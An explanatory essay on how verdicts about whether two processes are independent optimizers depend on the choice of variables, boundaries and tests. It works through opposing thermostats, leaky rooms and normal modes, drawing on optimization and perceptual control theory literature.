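# When Two Processes Count as Independent Optimizers: How the Verdict Depends on Variables, Boundaries and Level of Description

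## What would make two processes independent optimizers?

An optimizer is a process that tends to bring some quantity to a target or a high value, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A cyclist holding her line in a crosswind is an optimizer, and so is a crew building a house from a blueprint. Such processes often run side by side, as when two people ride a tandem or a driver and cruise control both control a car's speed. Whether each pair is two optimizers or one optimizer with two parts depends partly on the facts, and partly on what we mean by "separate" and which quantities we use to describe the pair.

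A research group's wiki page, *Defining optimization*, states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, and that people mostly trust themselves to recognise one. The proposed definitions differ a good deal. Hubinger and colleagues, in a 2019 definition quoted in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Other writers consider only a system's behaviour.

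### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the best-known behavioural definition. It defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and still reaches the target set when disturbed on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly stepping downhill on an error function. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the current estimate while the program runs, the next step starts correcting the error, and given enough time the program prints the same answer. A ball in a valley behaves similarly, and so does a tree, which keeps growing towards full size after a gardener cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one makes them come to rest somewhere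 else. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

Flint treats the thing that optimizes and the thing it optimizes as one system. The two are sometimes easy to tell apart, as when a robot moves a vase, but not in a tree. Flint considers natural selection and the tree's DNA as candidates for the "engine" and rejects both, the first because it doesn't drive the growth of a single tree, the second because DNA does nothing without the cell and the rest of the plant. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan raises the puzzle of whether a person's liver optimizes her bank balance, since she can't earn money without a working one. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He advises readers to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only whether the whole is an optimizing system.

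Suppose two crews in separate sealed chambers are each building their own house. Each chamber is an optimizing system. The pair is also an optimizing system, because it moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of targets (both houses built) and recovers from disturbance. The definition doesn't determine whether to count one optimizer or two, so counting them requires an added test of independence.

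### Describing a system

Before we can test whether two processes are independent optimizers, we have to choose how to describe the system. Suppose a shower has two dials, one for the share of hot water in the mix and one for the total flow. Ana senses the mix and tries to keep it half hot. Ben senses the flow and tries to keep it at ten litres a minute. These targets are their set points. Every second, each person corrects half of the remaining error.

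State variables are the quantities whose values together describe a system at a moment. The shower can be described by its mix and total flow, or by the flows in its hot and cold pipes, since either pair can be calculated from the other. Each pair is a factorization, a way of splitting the full state into components. A boundary separates the variables inside a process from those in its surroundings. Ana's boundary might be at her fingertips, or it might include the dial and the valve behind it. Coarse-graining means treating several detailed states as one, or replacing several variables with fewer, as when someone records only whether the water is comfortable. Together, these choices make up a frame.

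If the variables are the mix and the total flow, the next value of each doesn't depend on the present value of the other, because Ana reacts only to the mix and Ben only to the flow. If the variables are the flows in the two pipes, it does. Suppose the hot pipe carries four litres a minute. If the cold pipe also carries four, a second later the total has gone from eight to nine, the mix is still half hot, and the hot pipe carries 4.5. If the cold pipe is empty, the total goes from four to seven, the mix falls from all hot to three-quarters hot, and the hot pipe carries 5.25. So the answer reverses between the two descriptions, although the water, the hands and the question are the same. A flip is a reversal like this one, which comes only from changing the description.

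### Four tests

An independence verdict is the result of a stated test for whether two processes are separate optimizers. A verdict counts as flipping only if it changes while the test stays the same, and people who argue about independence often have different tests in mind. The four tests that matter most here come from multi-agent planning, information theory, causal modelling and decision theory, and no standard theory combines them. In what follows, X and Y are the present states of two processes, and X′ and Y′ are their states a moment later.

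- The influence test. X and Y are separate if the next state of each depends on its own present state and not on the other's: P(X′ | X, Y) = P(X′ | X), and P(Y′ | X, Y) = P(Y′ | Y).
- The statistical test. X and Y are separate if knowing one tells an observer nothing about the other. In symbols, their mutual information is zero, I(X; Y) = 0, which holds exactly when P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y).
- The adaptation test. Let π_X be the rule by which X acts. X and Y are separate if each changes its own rule when the consequences of its own actions change: π_X(w) ≠ π_X(v) for some two ways, w and v, in which the world might respond to X, with Y's rule held fixed, and likewise for π_Y.
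- The objective test. X and Y are separate if no single objective accounts for what they do jointly: there is no J(X, Y) that the two rules π_X and π_Y together maximize.

### Influence and statistical dependence

Work on teams of robots contains an earlier, precise version of the influence test. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) study several decision-makers who each see part of the world and share one objective. They define a two-robot problem as having independent transitions if the world state can be split into two parts, one for each robot, so that each robot's next local state depends only on its own local state and its own action. The probability of a joint transition is then the product of the two robots' individual transition probabilities, P = P₁ × P₂. Two rovers on open ground meet this condition, but it fails if they push the same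 obstacle from opposite sides, because where each ends up then depends on whether the other is pushing.

Moving independently isn't enough, though. A rover with its own wheels would still be under its neighbour's influence if it watched the neighbour and copied it. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore define independent observations as a second condition, which fails, for example, when one rover's flashlight changes what the other can see. Both conditions start from a way of splitting the state, which is what caused the problem in the shower example.

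Influence also comes in degrees. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) covers cases in which the other agents can shift one agent's transition probabilities by at most δ. Another measure, from information theory, is transfer entropy, I(X′; Y | X). *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) explains it as how much the present state of Y reduces uncertainty about the next state of X when the present state of X is already known. It is zero when the influence equation holds. But a positive value doesn't prove influence, because if an unrecorded third variable drives both processes, Y may help to predict X′ without influencing X. The way to test for influence is to intervene by setting Y from outside and checking whether X changes.

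The statistical test can apply to states at one moment or, in a stronger version, to whole histories. *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) describes an example of the stronger version, Polani's proposal to decompose a process into components that carry no information about each other and preserve their own information for all time.

Tests based on influence and statistics can give opposite answers. Suppose two copies of Flint's square-root program run on unconnected computers, starting from the same randomly chosen guess. Their estimates agree at every step, so you can tell one from the other, and the programs fail the statistical test for being separate. Yet overwriting the estimate on one machine doesn't affect the other. Transfer entropy correctly shows no influence between them because, as *Thermodynamic aspects of information transfer in complex dynamical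 systems* (2016) points out, it ignores static correlations due to common history.

Causation can also occur without correlation, and Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this is routine wherever there are control systems. His first example is a voltage source connected across a capacitor. The current is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes, so the voltage completely determines the current, but over a long run the correlation between the two is zero. If the voltage varies randomly and both are sampled at intervals longer than the time over which the voltage's past values help predict its later ones, the mutual information between the samples also tends to zero.

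Kennaway then simulates a simple controller for 1,000 seconds. It senses a quantity P, and its output O pushes P back towards a set point against a disturbance D. O acts directly on P, while D affects O only through P. Yet the correlation is 0.002 between O and P and −0.999 between O and D. A good controller cancels the disturbance, so its output mirrors D almost perfectly and P hardly moves. Correlation misses some dependence that mutual information detects, so these numbers don't settle the statistical test, but the sampled capacitor shows that mutual information can fail too. Although neither example contains two optimizers, the same mistake is possible with any pair that includes a good controller, so someone working only from records could declare a controller independent of the thing it controls.

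### Adaptation

Neither of those tests involves goals, so two rocks on a beach can pass both. The adaptation test is more selective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives its most developed form, defining an agent, roughly, as anything that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

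The running example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter who knew nothing about mice could identify the agent in four steps.

1. Give each variable a partner, a mechanism variable, that fixes how it responds to its causes. The partner of the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The partner of its position is the chance of slipping, and the partner of the reward is the chance that the cheese lies on the right.
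2. Find the causal links by holding every variable but one in place, varying one of those in place, and watching whether the free one changes. Lower the chance of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, let the mouse learn this over repeated trials, and its rule switches from right to left. Make the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and the rule switches again. So the cheese mechanism and the ice mechanism both have links to the decision rule.
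3. Sort out which links are terminal, meaning that they mark something the agent pursues for its own sake. A link from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds after W has lost its effects on everything downstream, and stops responding once V has lost its own. The cheese link passes. The ice link fails, because a mouse whose position has no bearing on cheese stops caring about ice.
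4. Read off the agents. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal link is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one out is a utility, their word for an objective. Decisions and utilities that a chain of terminal links connects all get the same colour, and each colour is one agent.

The procedure would give two mice in two boxes different colours. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the true picture under five assumptions. They consider the most restrictive to be that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent, which rules out some cases a modeller might care about. They call the others more benign, including the assumption that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. They also warn that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes.

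The adaptation test can therefore find no agents at all. If a heater is rewired to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat carries on as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They treat a trained AI policy with frozen settings the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. Flint's definition is broader and includes a room with a working thermostat, since the room returns to its target temperature after a disturbance. A reviewer commenting on *The ground of optimization* objects to this kind of breadth, arguing that the definition restates the standard idea of an attractor and leaves out learning, the ability to steer many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one you are in.

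The colouring rule can give two adapters the same colour, which complicates counting. Kenton and colleagues discuss an assistance game in which a human knows what she wants, a robot has to work it out by watching her, and both have the same utility. Each would change its own rule if its own actions began to have different effects, so there are two adapters. But the shared utility connects all of their decisions, so the procedure gives them all one colour. The case violates Kenton and colleagues' assumption about connected groups, and they regard the output as wrong and hope to repair it. I would not treat this as merely a bug, because colouring groups adapters by what they pursue, which is already a version of the objective test.

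In a smaller example, adaptation is nearly the only thing that distinguishes two agents. *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes two agents that always share one state, either 0 or 1. The state stays the same if they choose the same action and switches if they don't, and each agent earns a unit of reward when it stays the same. Each agent's next state depends on the other's action, their states always match, and the same event rewards them both, so the paper groups them as one agent with two action variables. But if matching actions began to switch the state, either agent would do better to change its own action while the other's stayed fixed, so if they can learn at all, they still count as two on the adaptation test.

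### Objectives

The objective test sounds the most natural of the four but needs the most careful wording. Without some restriction on J, no two processes ever count as separate. *Defining optimization* notes that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function, even if only the one that awards a point for doing exactly what happened. So J has to come from a limited set, such as simple objectives or objectives that someone wrote down before looking at the behaviour.

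A second problem is that separate objectives can be added together and treated as one. In the simplest class of problems that Goldman and Zilberstein describe, each robot has its own part of the state, the robots neither affect nor observe each other, and the global reward is the sum of local rewards. They call this equivalent to a set of independent problems, yet the summed reward is a single objective that accounts for everything the robots do. By the same reasoning, two strangers tending gardens in different countries would count as one optimizer of total garden quality. The sensible repair is to disallow any J that is merely the sum of an objective for X and an objective for Y.

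Even after the repair, the influence test and the objective test can disagree. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes rovers that follow separate routes and so never affect each other's movements. The value of a soil sample that one rover takes can still depend on what the other collects at nearby sites. When it does, the influence test separates the rovers, but the objective test joins them because the reward no longer splits into a part for each. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) has the same arrangement for any number of agents, and writes out the product formula for their independent movements under one global reward. In chess, the influence test joins the players because each move changes what the other player does next, but the objective test separates them because nobody would explain a game by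 an objective that both players are trying to raise.

### Taking one process away

A cruder test, which people try first, is to remove one process and check whether the target is still reached. The underlying idea is a definition of optimization that Filan discusses, in which a system X optimizes an objective J to the extent that J comes out much higher than it would if X didn't exist or did something random. In symbols, E[J | X present] is much greater than E[J | X absent]. Under the removal test, two processes X and Y count as separate if each still reaches its target without the other.

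In that post, Filan objects that the definition is too broad. Water is far more likely to escape from a bottle without its cap, but the cap is a rigid object that an optimizer designed, and Filan doesn't think it optimizes anything. The liver is his harder case because it is complicated and a person's bank balance would collapse without it. Removing something shows whether it is necessary, but many necessary things have no goal. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed a definition that avoids these counterexamples.

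The definition also misses some optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go, thinking hard and choosing moves that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or dies. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by the removal test he isn't optimizing for a win, which is absurd. He adapted the example from Frankfurt cases in the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which a person freely does something that a hidden device would have forced her to do if she had decided against it.

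One commenter doubts that the example works. The commenter argues that if Filan wanted above all for his side to win, then not handing over to Shin is a failure of optimization, and perhaps his real goal is to win by himself. But the commenter concedes that this argument is weakened by Filan not knowing Shin is there. That seems to defeat the objection, because Filan can hardly be faulted for not using help he doesn't know about, and his moves still depend on the board position in the way that made him look like an optimizer in the first place.

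The standby expert example shows that removing one process at a time can miss the joint effect of a pair. Shin wins the game without Filan, and Filan probably wins without Shin if his opponent is weak enough, so each player seems to make no difference when removed alone. Only removing both shows that the win depended on having at least one of them. The two are also not independent by the influence test, because Shin is watching the board and what he does next depends on how Filan plays.

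## Are two opposing thermostats in one room two optimizers or one?

In an invented example simple enough to solve exactly, a room contains a heater with a set point of 22 degrees and a cooler with a set point of 18. Both sense the same air temperature, T. The heater adds heat at the rate k₁(22 − T) and shuts off above 22. The cooler removes heat at the rate k₂(T − 18) and shuts off below 18. The gains, k₁ and k₂, are each device's output per degree of difference between T and its set point. One unit of output changes the room's temperature by one degree an hour, and we assume for now that no heat leaks through the walls.

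Between 18 and 22 degrees both machines run, so

dT/dt = k₁(22 − T) − k₂(T − 18).

Collecting the terms in T gives

dT/dt = (k₁ + k₂)(T* − T), where T* = (22k₁ + 18k₂) / (k₁ + k₂).

This is also the equation of a single thermostat with gain k₁ + k₂ and set point T*. If the gains are equal, T* is 20, and if the heater's gain is three times the cooler's, it is 21. If both gains are 1 and a burst of sunshine warms the room to 21, the temperature falls to about 20.4 in half an hour and 20.1 in an hour. A single thermostat with a gain of 2 and a set point of 20 that can both heat and cool would produce the same curve. So you can't tell which arrangement the room contains from a record of temperatures within this range, however long it is.

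The record determines only the total gain and T*, but the pair has two gains and two set points, so many different pairs produce the same record. For example, set points of 24 and 16 with unit gains also hold the room at 20.

The second process doesn't have to be a machine. If the cooler is replaced with a thin wall onto a cellar that stays at 18 degrees, heat still flows out in proportion to T − 18. Boillat's *Clone 1 A Stock with Two Competing Balancing Loops, a thermostat* adapts an exercise from Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, in which two "competing goal-seeking balancing loops" each pull a room's temperature towards a different goal. The wall fits that description as well as the cooler does, though hardly anyone would call a wall an optimizer.

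### A set point that nobody chose

In perceptual control theory, the 20 degrees is a virtual reference level. The theory, which William Powers set out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, explains behaviour as the work of many control loops, each acting to keep something it senses at a reference level, or set point. Kent McClelland, a sociologist who works with the theory, demonstrated the one-room result in 1993 at the annual meeting of the Control Systems Group. Two controllers acted on one variable with different reference levels. An experimenter who pushed on the variable from outside met the same resistance as from a single, "virtual" controller. Its gain was the sum of the two real gains, and its reference level lay between the two real ones, at a point that depended on their gains. Neither real controller reached its own reference level.

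McClelland studies collective control, in which several controllers act on the same thing. His recent work is about how social and cultural structures emerge from it, according to Grinnell College's *Kent McClelland*.

In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Richard Marken, a psychologist in the same school, describes a controlled variable as one that a system keeps in a reference state and protects from disturbances. The room's temperature looks like a variable controlled at 20, since it returns there after every disturbance, yet neither machine has 20 as its set point. A variable's return after a disturbance is therefore good evidence that something controls it, but poor evidence of how many controllers there are.

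The averaging depends on the proportional response, but many household thermostats only switch on and off. Suppose the heater warms the room by five degrees an hour whenever it is below 22, and the cooler cools it by three degrees an hour whenever it is above 18. Between those temperatures, the room warms by two degrees an hour until it reaches 22. It then stays there, with the heater on for three-fifths of the time. The temperature looks like the work of one thermostat set to 22, not a compromise between the two settings.

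### Finding the second machine

We can distinguish two opposing thermostats from a single one by recording their outputs as well as the temperature. At 20 degrees, with proportional control and unit gains, the heater adds two units and the cooler removes two. The effects cancel and the energy is wasted, whereas a single thermostat at its set point would be idle.

Powers calls this conflict. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces passages from his book in which he describes two control systems that act to hold the same quantity at different reference levels, so that one can correct its error only if the other has one. His example is two people who arrive at opposite sides of a swinging door. He adds that conflict does more damage when the control systems are better. This holds for the thermostats, where raising both gains from 1 to 10 leaves the room at 20 but increases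 each machine's output from two units to twenty.

Output records don't settle every question, though. In this range the two outputs always add up to four, because (22 − T) + (T − 18) = 4. Each output therefore determines the other, so the pair fails the statistical test for being separate. But the pair passes the influence test if the observer only watches. Since the heater's present output already determines the cooler's, adding the cooler's output doesn't improve a forecast of the heater's next output, and the transfer entropy is zero. Intervening reverses this verdict, because if the observer fixes the cooler's output at three units by hand, the room settles at 19 and the heater's output also rises to three. Zero transfer entropy gave the right verdict for the two copies of the square-root program, but it is misleading here because the machines influence each other through the air.

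Switching one machine off gives the plainest evidence. Without the heater the room falls to 18, and without the cooler it rises to 22. In a sealed room with one thermostat set to 20, disconnecting the heating element would change nothing until something cooled the room. By this removal test, the two machines are separate if their targets are 22 and 18, since each reaches its target when the other is off, and only then. If the target is 20, neither machine reaches it alone, so they count as one.

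Moving a set point may not reveal whether a room has one thermostat or two. Raising the heater's set point from 22 to 24 makes the room settle at 21, as would raising a single thermostat's set point by one degree. Setting the heater to 24 and the cooler to 16 keeps the room at 20 but doubles both outputs, a change that a person with only a thermometer would miss.

Outside the range from 18 to 22 degrees, one machine shuts off, and if the gains are equal, the total gain halves. At 16 degrees the pair warms the room by six degrees an hour, while a single thermostat with a gain of 2 and a set point of 20 would warm it by eight. A temperature record that extends beyond both ends of the range therefore shows changes of slope at 18 and 22. This suggests two machines, but one machine with an unusual response curve would produce the same record. Power readings and switching machines off provide better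 evidence.

### What the combined objective leaves out

With unit gains, the heater alone moves the temperature downhill on the curve ½(T − 22)², and the cooler alone moves it downhill on ½(T − 18)². Together they move it downhill on the sum:

½(T − 22)² + ½(T − 18)² = (T − 20)² + 4.

The 4 is a constant, so it has no slope and doesn't affect how the temperature moves. It is the combined error left at the best compromise temperature, so it measures the disagreement between the two machines. It would be 0 if both had the same set point, and 16 if the set points were 24 and 16. In general, it equals k₁k₂/(2(k₁ + k₂)) times the square of the gap between the set points. The single-thermostat description keeps the squared term and drops this constant.

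That is a problem for the objective test, which rules out mere sums. The two strangers' gardens are easy to tell apart because each half of the sum concerns a different garden. In the room, both halves concern the same temperature, so they combine into "stay close to 20", a simple objective that someone could write down without knowing it was a sum.

If the description includes only temperature, the objective test counts the two thermostats as one optimizer. If it also includes their outputs, the natural candidate for a shared objective becomes "hold 20 degrees without wasting power". A single thermostat meets this objective but the pair doesn't, so the test now counts two optimizers. Someone could still get the answer "one" by inventing an objective that rewards waste, but only after seeing the behaviour it had to fit.

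### When the outputs accumulate

A proportional controller's output depends only on its present error. An integral controller keeps adding to its output for as long as any error remains, which lets it remove an error completely where a proportional one would settle for a small one. Suppose both machines are of this kind, with outputs h for the heater and c for the cooler. The walls now leak half a degree an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside, and the outside temperature is 20. Then

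dh/dt = 22 − T, dc/dt = T − 18, and dT/dt = h − c + 0.5(20 − T).

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the net output, h − c, changes at the rate 2(20 − T). This equation describes a single integral thermostat with a set point of 20. The current temperature and net output are enough to predict their future values, and because the leak damps any swings, the room settles at 20. Adding the two equations shows that the total output, h + c, grows by four units every hour, whatever the temperature.

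The room starts at 20 degrees with both machines idle. After ten hours each machine is producing 20 units, and the room is still at 20 degrees. If the cooler can produce at most 60 units and the heater 100, the cooler reaches its limit after 30 hours, while the heater's output continues to climb. The room then warms, overshoots 22 degrees by almost a degree and settles at 22, with the heater producing 61 units and the cooler 60.

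The single-thermostat description is exactly right for 30 hours and then fails. Nobody could predict the failure from the temperature or the net output during those hours, but anyone with a separate meter on each machine could have predicted it to the hour. This is a stronger reason to count two machines than the wasted power, because the coarser description fails to predict the temperature, which was its only purpose.

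McClelland's 1993 demonstration had the same result. His two controllers had integrators in their outputs, so their efforts grew until one reached its maximum. The virtual controller existed only while the conflict was escalating. After that, the stronger controller controlled the variable as though the weaker one weren't there.

In *Cycles of Conflict*, McClelland (2014) later used perceptual control theory to simulate how violent conflicts develop over time. He was responding to the sociologist Randall Collins, whose theory of escalation relies heavily on positive feedback but doesn't specify it mathematically. The escalation in the room doesn't require positive feedback. Each thermostat is an ordinary negative-feedback loop, and the total grows at a steady rate because neither thermostat's error ever reaches zero.

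### Resisting the weather together

So far the machines have only worked against each other. To see where they help each other, go back to proportional control with unit gains, keep the leak of 0.5, and let the outside temperature vary. While both machines run, the room settles where

(22 − T) − (T − 18) + 0.5(T_out − T) = 0, so T = (40 + 0.5·T_out) / 2.5.

Each extra degree outside therefore warms the room by 0.5/2.5, or a fifth of a degree, compared with a full degree without any machines. The same calculation for each machine alone gives the other entries below.

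| Machines switched on | Warming per extra degree outside, from 18 to 22 | Warming per extra degree outside, from 22 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Heater only | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cooler only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1/5 | 1/5 |

On a mild day, either machine alone cuts the room's sensitivity to the weather by a factor of 3, and the pair cuts it by a factor of 5. Adding the second machine therefore reduces sensitivity from 1/3 to 1/5, a further factor of 5/3. If each machine is credited with what it does alone, the shares multiply to 9, which is more than 5. If each is credited with what it adds to the other, they multiply to only about 2.8. Crediting one machine with 3 and the other with 5/3 does give 5, but the split depends on which machine the observer switched on first. Taking the geometric mean over both orders gives each machine a fair share of √5, about 2.24, but neither machine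 cuts sensitivity by that factor in any actual run.

The two thermostats' contributions add when measured by loop gain, but not when measured by protection from the weather. *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) describes a control loop with four linear equations: the perception is proportional to the input, the error is the reference minus the perception, the output is proportional to the error, and the input combines the effects of the output and the disturbance. Together, they imply that the loop divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 plus the loop gain, which is the product of the constants around the loop. Each thermostat here has a loop gain of 2, because its gain is twice the leak. One thermostat alone therefore divides the weather's effect by 1 + 2 = 3, and the pair divides it by 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone asking how much of the room's stability is due to the heater has to specify which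 measure they mean.

On warm days, even a machine's loop gain can depend on whether the other machine is running. When it's 25 degrees outside, a heater on its own is off. If the cooler is also running, the room stays at 21, so the heater is on and can heat less when the afternoon gets warmer. This makes the room steadier, but only because the cooler is working against the heater.

Powers would probably have doubted that two opposing thermostats accomplish much. In Closed Loop's *Conflict, Belief, Standards* (1993), which reprints a discussion among members of the Control Systems Group, he doubts that people with contradictory goals accomplish anything beyond building up their own muscles and cancelling the effects of other people's. He was writing about competition in society, where the effort may achieve little else. In the room, the cancellation is only partial, because the steady parts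 of the two outputs cancel but the changes in them add up. When the room warms, the heater does less and the cooler does more, and both changes lower the temperature.

### How conflict can pass for weakness

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and see one feeble controller where there are two good ones. In Marken's *Conflict and Control* (1992), a post to the Control Systems Group's mailing list, he reports an experiment on partial conflict. A subject used a mouse to hold a cursor at a target position on a screen. The cursor's coordinates were

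x = a₁h + b₁v + d_x and y = a₂h + b₂v + d_y,

where h and v were the mouse's horizontal and vertical positions and d_x and d_y were disturbances that varied continuously. Marken used the determinant, D = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, as a measure of how close the two goals were to conflict. If h moves only x and v moves only y, D is well above zero and the goals don't interfere. If D is zero, the two goals compete for what is in effect one control, as the thermostats compete for one temperature. At any other value some mouse position satisfies both goals exactly, so Marken expected D to make no difference.

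The subject's error grew as D fell towards zero, and a model made of two independent control systems, one for x and one for y, produced almost the same mouse movements. With no disturbances, both the person and the model found the target. Marken gives no error figures and describes work he had started that weekend, so this is suggestive at best, but his point doesn't depend on exact numbers. The two systems in his model had high gain and controlled almost perfectly when D was large. When D was small, they were in near-conflict and controlled as badly as weak systems would. Someone who saw only the poor control might try to train the controllers, when the remedy was to end the conflict.

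The two thermostats look like one strong controller if we measure deviations from 20 degrees, but like a poor one with a permanent two-degree error if we measure them from 22.

Marken's *Cost of Conflict* (2016), an online demonstration, puts users in the same position. For 20 seconds the mouse controls a square normally. Then the program uses the sum of the horizontal and vertical mouse movements to move the square in both directions, so the user can move it only along a diagonal. Trying to hold it on target leaves a diagonal smear. Marken advises changing the goal, for instance by keeping the square on the vertical line for a while and then on the horizontal one. When he did this, the trace split into a vertical cluster and a horizontal one, revealing each control system in turn. Running the heater by day and the cooler by night would likewise let someone with only a thermometer tell the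 two thermostats apart.

Without such a separation, a good fit to the data is weak evidence for two controllers. Mansell's *Perceptual Control Theory as a Framework for Modelling the Function and Dysfunction of Living Systems* describes a model of why some people jump to conclusions when they reason about probabilities. In the model, two control systems conflict, and Mansell reports that weighting their gains differently can reproduce every outcome in the individual data. This shows that conflict could explain the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a single controller with an adjustable set point, for the same reason that the temperature record can't.

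### One designer or two

On the adaptation test, neither thermostat is an agent unless the analysis includes its designer. Kenton and colleagues concede that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They don't discuss a pair of thermostats, but if their view is extended to a pair, the number of optimizers depends on how many designers there were and what each was trying to achieve.

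A single competent designer would be very unlikely to have chosen these settings. If she wanted 20 degrees, she would have set both machines to 20. If she would accept anything from 18 to 22, she would have swapped the two numbers, setting the heater to 18 and the cooler to 22. Neither machine would then run between those temperatures, and the pair would clearly serve one objective. The wasted power in the original room is some evidence for two designers, though one careless designer could also explain it.

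If the two designers could change their set points, they would make the conflict worse. Suppose the thermostats have equal gains and the room is at 20 degrees. The heater's designer wants 22, so she raises her set point to 26. The cooler's designer wants 18, so he then lowers his to 10, and she responds by raising hers to 34. Over these three changes, each machine's output rises from two units to four, then eight, then twelve. The thermostats are still proportional controllers, but the designers act as the integral controllers did, because they keep adjusting for as long as an error remains.

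The machines, the temperature and the power readings are the same whether there was one designer or two, as long as nobody touches the settings. Kenton and colleagues' method of varying one thing while holding everything else fixed suggests how to tell the two cases apart. We could lock the heater's dial at 22, then give its designer a reason to want the room one degree warmer. If she also designed the cooler, she will raise its set point from 18 to 20, because that is the only way left to warm the room. If someone else designed the cooler, he has no reason to change it, because the room's temperature is the same as before. The heater's dial must be locked because otherwise she would turn it up and he would adjust the cooler in response to the warmer room, so both dials would move even though there were two designers.

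## How can a change of state variables make coupled processes independent?

Now give each thermostat its own room. The warm room has a set point of 22 degrees, the cool room has a set point of 18, and the wall between them leaks. Both thermostats can heat and cool, and both have a gain of 1. Each degree of difference between the rooms moves half a degree an hour through the wall. If W and C are the two temperatures, then

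dW/dt = (22 − W) + 0.5(C − W) and dC/dt = (18 − C) + 0.5(W − C).

Both temperatures appear in both equations, so the rooms are not separate by the influence test. The rooms settle at 21 and 19 degrees. At those temperatures, the warm room's thermostat adds heat at one degree an hour, the wall carries it across, and the cool room's thermostat removes it.

Let S be the total, W + C, and let G be the gap, W − C. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

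dS/dt = 40 − S and dG/dt = 2(2 − G).

The total S and the gap G now each have a future that depends only on their own value, so the influence test counts two separate processes. Recording only the total would lose information, but recording both loses none, because W is half of S + G and C is half of S − G.

Suppose someone opens a window and the warm room drops to 17 degrees. Over the next 42 minutes the cool room falls from 19 to 18.5 before recovering, although only the warm room was disturbed. If we instead track the total of the two temperatures and the gap between them, both start four degrees below their targets, and each returns at its own rate. After an hour the total's error has shrunk by 63 percent and the gap's by 86 percent. The effects of interventions are consistent with the equations. Holding the warm room at 25 raises the cool room to 20.3, but warming both rooms by one degree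 changes the total without affecting the gap.

Neither of the new processes is a thermostat. Both machines drive the total towards 40, the sum of their set points. They also pull the gap towards four degrees, but the wall pulls it equally hard towards zero, so it settles at two. Turning the warm room's dial up to 24 raises the total's target from 40 to 42 and the gap's from two to three. To raise only the total's target, someone has to turn both dials up by the same amount.

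The objective test also flips. The temperatures move downhill on

½(W − 22)² + ½(C − 18)² + ¼(W − C)².

The last term comes from the wall and involves both rooms, so this is not merely an objective for one room plus an objective for the other, and the test counts one optimizer. In the new variables the same quantity is

¼(S − 40)² + ½(G − 2)² + 2,

which is a mere sum, so the test counts two.

A change of variables can just as easily create a coupling. Seal the wall and raise the gain of the cool room's thermostat to 3. Then dW/dt = 22 − W and dC/dt = 3(18 − C), and the rooms are independent. But

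dS/dt = 76 − 2S + G and dG/dt = S − 2G − 32.

If the total is two degrees too low, it recovers at two degrees an hour when the shortfall is in the warm room and at six when it is in the cool room, so predicting the total requires knowing the gap. If the gains had been equal, the sealed rooms would have been independent in both descriptions.

### Normal modes and their limits

The leaky rooms are a case of a general result about linear systems, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. If we measure the n variables from their resting values, the system becomes dx/dt = −Ax, where A is an n × n matrix of constants. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of displacements that grows or fades without changing shape. If A has n eigenvectors, none of which is a combination of the others, we can use the amount of each pattern as a new variable. Each new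 variable then follows its own equation, dyᵢ/dt = −λᵢyᵢ, with rate λᵢ. The patterns are called the system's normal modes. For the two leaky rooms, the new variables are the total and the gap, with rates of 1 and 2.

When the rooms are the same size and heat crosses the walls equally well in both directions, A is symmetric and the modes exist for any gains. With gains of 1 and 3, the leak back at 0.5, and W and C measured from their resting temperatures, the modes are W + 0.24C, with a rate of 1.38, and C − 0.24W, with a rate of 3.62. An apartment block of thermostats would likewise split into as many independent processes as it has rooms, though each process might involve every room.

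The method can even split a thermostat and the room it controls into two independent processes. Suppose a room has a single integral thermostat, whose output h keeps growing while the room is too cold, and the walls leak 2.5 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside. If h and the room temperature T are measured from their resting values, then dh/dt = −T and dT/dt = h − 2.5T. The two variables form a control loop, yet h − 2T decays at a rate of 2 per hour, h − 0.5T decays at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and neither combination affects the other. An influence test that allows every linear change of variables must therefore count this system as a pair of independent processes.

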